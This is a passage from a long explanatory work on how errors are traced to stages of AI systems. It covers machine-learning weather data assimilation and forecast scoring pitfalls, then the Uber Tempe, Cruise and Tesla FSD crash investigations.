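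Because Gupta and colleagues could read HealDA's analysis, they could look for the cause of its errors. They compared its errors in 2021, a training year, with those in 2022, which was not used for training. Errors in weather patterns about a thousand kilometres across, which matter most for the growth of forecast errors, were much larger in 2022, so the network had partly memorised its training data. Twenty years of data contain only about 7,300 days, a small number of examples from which to learn the state of the whole planet. The researchers suggest training on more data. They had tried adding a background forecast, the traditional remedy for missing information, but it improved the analysis by only about 10%. Some sudden jumps in error also coincided with periods when satellite data were missing, notably in May 2022.

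The swap also exposed a mismatch in resolution between two stages. A fourth forecast model, Pangu-Weather, became unstable in its first few steps when it started from HealDA's analysis. It was also unstable when it started from ERA5 at the same coarse resolution, but it did much better from ERA5 at the finer resolution on which it had trained. Without the ERA5 runs, someone might have blamed HealDA for the instability.

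Separation did not guarantee that all of HealDA's inputs were real observations. Gupta and colleagues later discovered that two of them, a temperature and a humidity, were values that another weather centre's software had copied from its background forecast, so information from a physics-based model had entered a system meant to work without one. They retrained HealDA without these values and without other processed products, such as satellite-derived winds. The main conclusion still held, but HealDA's error in 500 hPa geopotential rose from 46.6 to 49.3. Its forecasts from one set of start times reached a given error 13 hours earlier than those from ERA5, compared with 10 hours before the retraining.

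Beucler and colleagues note that models trained on reconstructions such as ERA5 can have a muted butterfly effect, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state do not grow as they would in the real atmosphere. If the forecast models in this experiment have this flaw, changing the starting state could appear to harm the forecasts less than it really does. However, HealDA's most important errors are large in scale, so the effect on this experiment may be small.

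### Good scores from a poor analysis

Developers often judge an assimilation system by the forecasts made from its analysis (the estimated starting state), because errors are easier to detect after they have grown. Gupta and colleagues warn that this hides the quality of the analysis. A group with a mediocre analysis and an excellent forecast model can report a good score, although that model would probably do even better starting from the ERA5 reanalysis. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend testing the analysis by itself and running the same forecast model from different starting states.

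Blurring can also make a forecast seem more accurate than it is. If a forecast places a storm of the right strength 200 km too far east, a typical error score penalises it twice, for the missing storm in the west and the false storm in the east. A forecast that spreads a weak patch of bad weather over both places may score better, although it is less useful to anyone who needs to know how strong the wind will be. On the log plot, blurring flattens the slope, which looks like the result of a better forecast model. Gupta and colleagues point out that Aardvark matched or beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast only at the longest lead times, when its maps were visibly smooth. FuXiWeather2 was trained to minimise average absolute error over several steps, which also tends to favour smooth forecasts, so some of its advantage on 91% of scores may come from blurring.

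The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of forecast system. Weather centres often score each forecast against their own later analysis. If a centre used the long-term average weather as both its forecast and its analysis, it would get a perfect score every day. Gupta and colleagues tested a realistic version of this problem with humidity about three kilometres up. They scored three ensembles against ERA5 and then against HealDA's smoother analyses. All three appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of useful forecast with the second reference, although the forecasts had not changed. When the analysis and the forecast are both too smooth, their errors compensate and the score improves.

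Analyses also differ in how many hours of later observations they use. ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later, whereas its estimate for 6 a.m. uses only three hours of later observations. In the FourCastNet3 tests, the extra observations added about three to six hours of forecast skill. Other comparisons have shifted by 12 hours or more for similar reasons. A gain of 24 hours normally takes about a decade of work on traditional models, so these choices can determine whether a new system seems to be a breakthrough.

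This makes Huracan's 80.2% hard to interpret, because Ni and colleagues scored Huracan and ECMWF's ensemble each against its own analysis. They acknowledge that Huracan's analyses are slightly smoother. Scoring the same ECMWF ensemble forecasts against ECMWF's own analysis instead of ERA5 lowered their one-day error score for surface temperature from 0.41 to 0.30, so the choice of reference can greatly affect either system's score. Blurring improves scores much less for 500 hPa geopotential, which consists mostly of large, smooth patterns. On that measure, Huracan's five-day error score was about 130 and ECMWF's was 114. These scores come from different test years, and Gupta and colleagues read Huracan's from a graph, but Ni and colleagues also found Huracan slightly behind on geopotential.

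### Splitting a forecast's uncertainty between two stages

Almeida and colleagues studied how much of the uncertainty in Aardvark's forecasts enters when its encoder reads the observations, and how much enters when its processor moves the weather forward. They added random noise to the encoder, and the model learned during training how strong that noise should be in different conditions. In the processor, they used *dropout*, which switches off a random 5% of selected internal values at each step. They made seven versions of the starting state and ran each one forward seven times with different dropout patterns, which gave 49 forecasts.

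For one quantity *y*, such as tomorrow's temperature in one place, let *n* be the encoder noise and *d* the dropout pattern. With the observations fixed, the variance of the forecasts splits exactly:

Var(y) = Var_n(E_d[y]) + E_n(Var_d[y])

Here E is an average and Var is a variance, each taken over the source of randomness shown in its subscript. The first term is the encoder's part, which measures how much the average forecast changes from one starting state to another. The second is the processor's part, which measures the average scatter among forecasts that share a starting state.

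With only seven runs per starting state, the group averages would differ by chance even if the encoder added no noise. If W is the average variance within the groups and B is the variance of the seven group averages, the estimates are

processor part = W

encoder part = B − W/7

If W is 7 and B is 1.5, for example, dropout alone would produce a variance of 1 among the averages, so the encoder's part is 0.5. Without the subtraction, the encoder's part would seem three times as large. Almeida and colleagues set negative results to zero.

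The encoder accounted for 13% of the variance at day one and 4% at day ten. Almeida and colleagues measured the variance within the ensemble, which represents its estimated uncertainty. Each stage's share depends on how much randomness that stage adds, so a stage that makes large errors can still have a small share. The encoder's small share is therefore compatible with the HealDA result, in which Gupta and colleagues measured how much a better starting state would improve the forecast and found that the starting state caused most of the loss.

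Aardvark's encoder produced too little spread for the size of its errors. The *spread-skill ratio* divides the spread of an ensemble by the actual error of its average, so a well-calibrated ensemble scores about 1. At analysis time, before the processor had run, the ratio was only 0.60, and for 500 hPa geopotential it was 0.43. Since variance is the square of spread, a ratio of 0.60 means the encoder supplied only about a third of the variance needed to match its errors. But by day one, the ratio for the whole system was 1.03. The processor's extra spread had made up for the encoder's shortfall, so the day-one ratio alone would not show that the spread was wrongly divided between them.

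A control experiment supports this explanation. Almeida and colleagues trained a processor on starting states without random noise, so that its dropout could not learn to compensate for uncertainty in the analysis. The encoder's share at day one rose from 14% to 25%, although the ensemble became less skilful at short lead times. From day five, the two versions agreed to within two percentage points. The encoder's share is therefore a lower limit on the contribution of the observations, and the processor's share is an upper limit on the contribution of the model. The processor's share also includes any interaction between the two sources of randomness.

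### Checking the split by withholding observations

Almeida and colleagues tested their split by hiding one kind of observation from the encoder and rerunning the whole ensemble. If the encoder's part represents uncertainty from observations, it should rise while the processor's part stays the same. The test could have failed, for instance if the processor's part had risen instead.

Withholding data from IASI, a satellite infrared instrument, raised the encoder's variance by 66–84% over days one to four but changed the processor's by at most about 10%. Withholding weather balloon data changed both variances by only about 1%. This suggests that the encoder made little use of balloon data, which could help explain Aardvark's poor forecasts of pressure and geopotential, since operational systems use balloons to constrain these variables. The encoder also received no aircraft data.

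In the same test, withholding IASI, the most influential source, changed the ensemble's total variance by only −3% to +4%. The encoder contributed so little of this variance that even a large increase in its contribution barely changed the total, and the processor's variance fell slightly at short lead times. A forecaster who looked only at the total spread would have had almost no warning that the IASI data were missing.

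Once the ensemble exists, each withholding experiment takes only a few hours on one graphics processor. Converting Aardvark also reduced the average forecast's error by 11%. But Almeida and colleagues tested one system on one year of weather, and they always used noise in the encoder and dropout in the processor. Swapping the two methods would show how much of the split depends on that choice. The split also describes only uncertainty. It can indicate that a storm forecast is doubtful mainly because of the observations, but if the storm does not arrive, it cannot show which stage was wrong.

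### Tracing an error to individual observations

Laloyaux and colleagues worked on GraphDOP, where nobody can inspect or replace the starting state. They adapted a method that weather centres have used for decades to estimate whether each observation made a forecast better or worse. The method uses gradients, which show how much an output would change after a small change in an input. Training a neural network already involves calculating gradients, so the researchers could extend the calculation back to the observations.

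They compared two forecasts for the same time. One used the real observations, *o*. The other used the values *p* that GraphDOP had predicted for those observations 12 hours earlier. If e is the forecast's squared error against later measurements, the difference is approximately

e(o) − e(p) ≈ Σᵢ (oᵢ − pᵢ) × ½[∂e/∂xᵢ(o) + ∂e/∂xᵢ(p)]

summed over all the observations. The first factor is how far observation *i* differed from what GraphDOP expected. The second is the average sensitivity of the error to that input. Suppose GraphDOP expected a satellite reading of 250 K, the satellite measured 252 K, and each extra kelvin reduced the error by 0.3 units. That observation's impact is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, so it helped. A positive number means that it made the forecast worse.

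In the first months of 2023, most types of observation reduced the 12-hour error, but channels 4 and 17 of a microwave instrument called ATMS increased it. Both channels pick up a mixture of signals from the ground and the air, which Laloyaux and colleagues suggest may be hard for GraphDOP to interpret. They could not have identified these channels from the final score alone, and the finding gives developers something specific to investigate.

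Gradients can also show where GraphDOP gets its information, even without calculating an error. In November 2022, the remains of Hurricane Martin crossed the Atlantic as a storm and reached Ireland. GraphDOP's 24-hour forecast of air pressure in Ireland was most sensitive to water-vapour readings just west of the island, where the storm was at the time. For forecasts two and three days ahead, the sensitive region lay further west, around the low-pressure systems there. This is better evidence that GraphDOP follows moving weather than a good score would be, though Laloyaux and colleagues call their physical interpretation speculative.

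An accurate observation can still be counted as harmful. In northern Canada, GraphDOP's temperature forecasts were too cold by a few tenths of a degree. An accurate reading that was colder than GraphDOP predicted tended to make the forecast even colder, so the method was more likely to count it as harmful. The new river gauge was also counted as harmful because of a fault in the predictor. Deleting every observation with a positive score could therefore remove correct measurements and leave the fault in place.

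The gradient also runs through the whole network without an intermediate state that people can read. If channel 17 makes a forecast worse, the instrument may be noisy, GraphDOP may extract the wrong information from its signal, or GraphDOP may extract the right information but use it wrongly in the forecast. The method gives the same kind of number in each case. The method is also approximate. Laloyaux and colleagues applied it to a reduced version of GraphDOP with fewer instruments, so the full version may use these channels differently.

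An obvious next step is to remove the two channels and see whether the forecasts improve. *A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics-based IFS* (Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) compares experiments in which ECMWF withheld observations from its physics-based model and from an AI forecast model. Laloyaux and colleagues had not yet run such an experiment for the channels they identified in GraphDOP. If removing the channels did improve the forecasts, developers would have a good reason to leave them out, but they would still not know whether GraphDOP had misread or misused them.

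## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and what the logs showed

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. Investigators could work this out because the car had stored the output of each stage of its software separately.

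### The last 5.6 seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a modular pipeline that Uber had installed in a Volvo XC90. The measurement stage was perception software that combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

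Path-prediction software then estimated where each object would go, using its past positions (its tracking history) and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. A planner used the predicted paths to choose the car's steering and speed.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, lists each part's output as the car approached at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

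| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drive on |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Drive on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drive on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drive on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating | Slow gently for a planned right turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Same |
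| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Same |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency: hold back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow gradually |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

The radar and lidar records show that the system could detect the woman in the dark. From the car's movements alone, investigators would have learned only that it barely slowed down. The video might have misled them into thinking the system could not detect her, because she becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact. That possibility also comes up in investigations of camera-based driver assistance.

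Uber gave the NTSB a data summary and a playback of the sensor data. Volvo's recorders confirmed the car's speed and movements but held no information about labels or predicted paths, so the investigators depended on Uber, the company they were investigating, for that information.

### A fault between the stages

Predicting where a walking person will be takes at least two observations. If p(t) is her position across the road at time *t*, the simplest forecast for τ seconds later is

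p(t) + τ × [p(t) − p(t − Δ)] / Δ

where Δ is the time between the observations. When the label changed, Uber's software treated her as a new object and stopped using p(t − Δ). With only one position, it could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. The lanes were 4.1 metres wide, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses that distance in about three seconds. Over that time, a stationary prediction is wrong by a whole lane.

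At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software again had some history for the current label, but only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of it. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist normally would. At 1.5 seconds, the label had changed again and the software treated her as stationary. It planned to steer around her on the right, towards where she was walking.

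The measurement stage was at fault for never labelling her as a pedestrian, but her tracking history could have been lost even if every part had worked as designed. A classifier can reasonably revise a label as the car gets closer, and a predictor can reasonably start afresh with a new object. The mistake was in the rule connecting them, which treated a new label as a new object. The classifier might have passed tests on individual scans, and the predictor might have passed tests on objects with steady labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that separate tests need far less data therefore applies only if someone also tests the connections.

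A modular design can cause this kind of error. The sensors followed the woman until the crash, but the software discarded information about her movement at the interface between modules. A merged system doesn't need matching labels to use an object's past positions. It could still fail to predict her path, but investigators would have no list of labels to help them trace the failure.

The prediction stage was also flawed, because it gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it might still have predicted the victim's crossing from her speed if the system had labelled her a pedestrian throughout. Uber knew that people crossed elsewhere. Its operators practised for such encounters with motorised dummies, and they told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

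The logs do not show why the classifier failed. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it indicates that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, which would mean the missing crosswalk affected the prediction rather than the label. Separate records can show which label was wrong without showing what in the sensor data produced it.

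### One second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could cause violent braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

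The delay was not the only problem. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even with the full 7 m/s² from the first instant, it would have needed

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. With the gradual build-up as well, a rough calculation gives an impact at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. Removing the delay and keeping the limits would probably not have prevented the collision.

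The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could brake harder, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, and the system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph.

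Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be optimistic. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the collision or slowed substantially. Either better braking or a better prediction could have prevented the death, even if the other fault had remained. The logs show several faults but do not establish any one of them as the cause.

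### Why the component did not settle responsibility

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not cite any part of the software. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

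The NTSB traced three of the contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and lacked measures against people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works (complacency). The NTSB also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

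These findings fit the logs. Uber had designed its braking to rely on an operator stepping in, so the operator was in effect part of the system. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at them but rarely checked the video. Research consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring automation, so the operator was likely to fail too.

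To fix the fault, an engineer needs to know that changing an object's label erased its tracking history. Deciding who was responsible means asking why Uber tested a car with that fault on public roads, and what it did to protect people from faults it had not found. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, so its statement of probable cause does not fully settle who was responsible.

### Uber's repairs and its simulation

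Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact. It also resolved the two obstacles to keeping Volvo's emergency braking on alongside its own system, by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on a rule for which system had priority.

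The company reported no increase in false alarms at 25 mph without the delay, but it had introduced the delay in cars it was testing at up to 45 mph.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB, the company said this version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted her path correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

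The result is plausible, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a crash that its engineers had already studied, and the simulation tested all the changes at once. Because the new version labelled the pedestrian correctly, the simulation cannot show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough while the labels were still changing. Since the old software had separate stages, engineers could have answered that by rerunning it with one repair at a time, as they do in attribution tests on other chains of components.

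### The Cruise crash: a frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what the company had told officials.

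Exponent traced the second movement to a wrong estimate of where the woman was. Just before impact, she was so low and close to the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The collision software used the latest record of her position, which placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it registered a side impact. The car therefore began to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

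The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not accept its position as a place to stop, and the car moved. Exponent called the false side-impact detection the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. It finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others and the software treated this as a malfunction. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them after that.

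The engineers found all this by replaying the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, a tool Cruise had developed. They could compare the recorded position with the video. They could also establish that the decision to pull over was not affected by the software's intermittent classification of the pedestrian, a problem also seen in Tempe. After a collision, Cruise's software responded to every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

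The records show another case, before the taxi hit the woman, in which one stage's output contained a warning that the next stage didn't use. The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. The planner checked whether either path would cross the taxi's own, but not whether the two would cross each other.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the published figures to challenge the claim in Exponent's summary that the taxi might have been unable to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds earlier. Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact completely, so a taxi that had reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had about two seconds to spare. Koopman could make this argument because the reports included timings for individual events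 as well as conclusions.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023 and said that the updated version would have kept the car still after the impact. *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), repeats this claim and notes that Cruise has since ceased operations. Cruise's claim, like Uber's simulation, is a company's account of how its own fix would have performed.

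### Records that outsiders could not see

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer who had examined data from the company's remote assistance centre told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew before the company met officials later that day. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but that connection problems probably disrupted it in three of them. The staff did not tell the state and federal regulators about the dragging and relied on the video to show it. In some early messages to regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her, Fortune (2024) reported.

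San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that day and discussed the dragging. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting, but Koopman notes that Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. According to Koopman, Cruise shared the full video with the department in meetings between October 13 and 16. Cruise kept driverless taxis with the same collision software on the road in California for the three weeks before the department suspended their permits on October 24.

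Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Exponent also worked for Cruise, relied on data from Cruise, and had read the company's own analysis of the causes. Cruise pointed out that Exponent's analysis agreed with its own, but this is weaker confirmation than if Exponent had worked independently from the start.

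Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis was heavily redacted. The public version includes the conclusion that the woman's recorded position was wrong, but redacts much of the data and reasoning behind it. Most people outside Cruise had to accept a summary of what had passed between the stages of its system, which the company's engineers could read for themselves.

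## End-to-end driving and the investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Since the Tempe crash, several companies, including Tesla, have replaced pipelines like Uber's with networks trained end to end. These networks may not produce the stage-by-stage records that investigators used in the Tempe case. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and accelerates from camera images while a human driver supervises. In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog or dust with FSD engaged, including one that killed a pedestrian.

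This investigation is a poor test of end-to-end driving because the fatal crash almost certainly happened under older software with hand-written control code, and NHTSA is now concentrating on a separate component that should detect when the cameras lose visibility.

### From separate stages to one network

Researchers have trained networks to steer directly from images since the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2016, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a larger network on about 72 hours of driving to convert front-camera images into steering commands. Neither network produced a list of lanes or vehicles that anyone could check.

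Some later designs restored readable outputs. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes one, UniAD, which has modules for tracking road users, mapping the road, forecasting movement and planning a path. The modules are trained together to improve the final plan. People can view the tracked vehicles as boxes and the forecasts as lines. But the modules pass each other lists of unlabelled numbers, and the boxes show only part of what those numbers contain. The planner could therefore rely on information missing from the boxes, as with leakage in concept bottleneck models.

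Companies describe their own systems in similar terms, and outsiders can rarely check the descriptions. Tesla said in its release notes for FSD version 12, quoted in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla begins public roll out of FSD Beta v12*, that a single end-to-end network had replaced over 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, said in December 2025 that it trains its system end to end but also has it produce readable descriptions of objects and roads, partly to check the driving as it happens. The Mobileye design described earlier has the readable sensing state in a branch beside the driving commands.

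All three companies can thus say they use end-to-end training, but investigators need to know whether the plan changes when somebody corrects the readable output.

### Networks that copy the wrong cue

Developers often train a driving network to imitate the actions of human drivers. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows how this can go wrong. In its main example, a dashboard light visible to the camera comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recorded driving very well. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never brakes.

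An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes in ten separate spells. A rule that copies the driver's action from the previous frame is wrong only at the start and end of each spell, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. But a car that isn't braking when it starts to follow this rule will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in video games, where the trained system played worse after they drew the player's previous action on the screen. To fix this, they trained one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs, then found the right subset by letting the system play or by asking the expert what to do in a few situations. They needed these interventions because the recordings fitted both the right and the wrong explanation of the expert's actions.

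A readable interface does not prevent causal confusion. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of Waymo trained a planner on a drawn map of the road and its users instead of on raw images. The planner still tended to continue the car's past motion without learning the reasons for it, so they hid the past motion in a random half of the training examples. But the interface made the problem easier to study, because they could add or remove an object on the map and see whether the plan changed.

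Causal confusion also affects comparisons of performance. Hu and colleagues reported that UniAD planned better when its planner used the tracking and forecasting modules. They measured this partly by how closely its planned path matched a human driver's. Li, Yu and colleagues then showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) that a simple network could come close to the leading systems on that test without camera images, using only the car's own motion and a general command such as "turn left". A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system has read the road correctly.

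Tests in which the car's choices affect what happens next are more informative. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that a planner based on hand-written rules beat learned planners in such a simulation. But the simulation gave every planner the correct positions of other road users, so it didn't test perception, where a single combined system might help most. Learned planners have also had much more data in the three years since.

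### NHTSA's question changed

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after Tesla reported four crashes in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the possible defect as a failure of the system "to react appropriately" to such conditions, which could mean a fault at almost any stage from the camera to the brakes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The increase comes from adding newer model years and doesn't mean the problem has spread. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including the fatal one, and lists six more incidents to examine.

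The alleged defect is now narrower. NHTSA is asking whether FSD's *degradation detection system* detects when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warns the driver in time. Tesla introduced this component in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

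A late alert can be as useless as none. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s), its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and it then brakes at 7 m/s². It needs

29 × 1.5 + 29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 104 metres

to stop, which is about 3.6 seconds of travel at its original speed. An alert in the last second would leave the driver no time even to start braking.

### The fatal crash and the software version

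The fatal crash happened just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, on Interstate 17 in Arizona. According to KQED, two vehicles had collided and blocked a lane, and people from a third had got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit the third vehicle and one of those people, a 71-year-old woman. (NHTSA dates the crash to November 28, perhaps because it was already past midnight in Coordinated Universal Time.)

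Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that blinding sun glare caused the earlier collisions, so human drivers had also failed to cope with the light at that spot. The crash alone therefore cannot show that FSD handled glare worse than people do. This doesn't excuse the system, since a driver who cannot see can slow down.

The car was also probably not driven by an end-to-end system. Tesla first gave version 12 to members of the public in January 2024, about two months after the crash, and only its employees had tested it before then. That version also changed only city driving. Electrek's *Tesla pushes end-to-end neural networks for highway driving* reports that highway driving used different software until version 12.5.6.3, which Tesla released widely in late 2024 and only for cars with its newer computer. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy,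 contrasted the new highway software with the "previous explicit control stack".

Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* lists the other three of the original four crashes: one on a California highway during a dust storm in January 2024, one in Virginia in March and one in fog in Ohio in May. If FSD was using its highway software on the California road, that car too was running hand-written control code. The Virginia and Ohio cars may have been running version 12, depending on the type of road and whether their owners had installed the update.

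At least one of the nine crashes, and probably two, therefore involved a system in which a perception stage passed its results to separate control software. In November 2024 and again in July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the FSD version in each crash, but it did not list the versions in its 2026 summaries. Until NHTSA releases them, outsiders cannot compare the crashes under the old design with those under the new one.

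Even a full list would not allow a fair comparison, because between late 2023 and 2026 Tesla changed its cameras, training data and visibility detector as well as its driving network. A cleaner test would replay the recorded sensor data from each crash through both versions of the software, with the same visibility detector, as Uber's engineers could have done with one repair at a time. The replay would be most reliable until the two versions chose different actions, because after that the recorded images would no longer match what the car would have seen.

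### What "never detected" leaves open

NHTSA's statement about the vehicles ahead comes closest to error attribution in this case. It points to the measurement stage but combines two different failures. Either the system never detected a vehicle, possibly because glare hid it completely in the image, or it had evidence of the vehicle at some point and then lost track of it, which is closer to what happened in Tempe.

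The statement also doesn't show what the driving commands depended on. With the newer software, if a vehicle doesn't appear on the display, the whole network might have missed it, or only the readable branch.

NHTSA has asked for records that could distinguish between some of these possibilities. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, contains 24 requests covering nearly every step between the camera and the driver.

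| Possible failure | Records that NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Glare or fog hid the vehicle from the cameras | Video from the car, and detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| The vehicle was visible, but FSD missed it | Video with and without the system's annotations |
| FSD detected the vehicle but planned badly | Drawings of the planned path and nearby road users |
| The visibility detector missed the glare or fog | Error counts, training data and cutoff for the detector |
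| The detector noticed, but nobody told the driver | Counts of internal and driver-facing alerts |
| The alert came too late | Time between the last alert and the crash |

The planned path is the hardest of these to interpret in a merged system. It shows the route the system planned for the car, so a path straight through a stopped vehicle confirms that something went wrong before the braking stage. It cannot show whether the network failed to represent the vehicle or represented it and gave it too little weight. In a system like Uber's, the list of objects could show which of these happened.

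Relying only on cameras also makes errors harder to attribute, whatever the system's architecture. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar records showed that the woman was detectable in the dark. In a car with only cameras, the images are both the system's input and the main evidence of what it should have detected. If a saved frame is white with glare, investigators have no other sensor data from the car to show where the other vehicle was, though police measurements or another driver's video may help.

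The saved picture might also differ from what the network received. Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon counting" and that this eliminates the degradation from glare. The network appears to use the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, so a vehicle could be present in the readings but not be visible in the picture. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

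### The visibility detector has its own right answer

The degradation detection system is easier to investigate than the driving network because people can check whether it correctly detects when visibility is too poor. An engineer can collect images with fog, glare and dust, label them, and count the detector's mistakes, even if the network that steers the car is completely merged.

NHTSA asked for exactly these counts, for two versions of the detector called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". If TP is the number of degraded scenes that the detector catches, FN the number it misses, FP the number of false alarms and TN the number of clear scenes that it correctly passes, then

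share of degraded scenes caught = TP / (TP + FN)

share of clear scenes with a false alarm = FP / (FP + TN)

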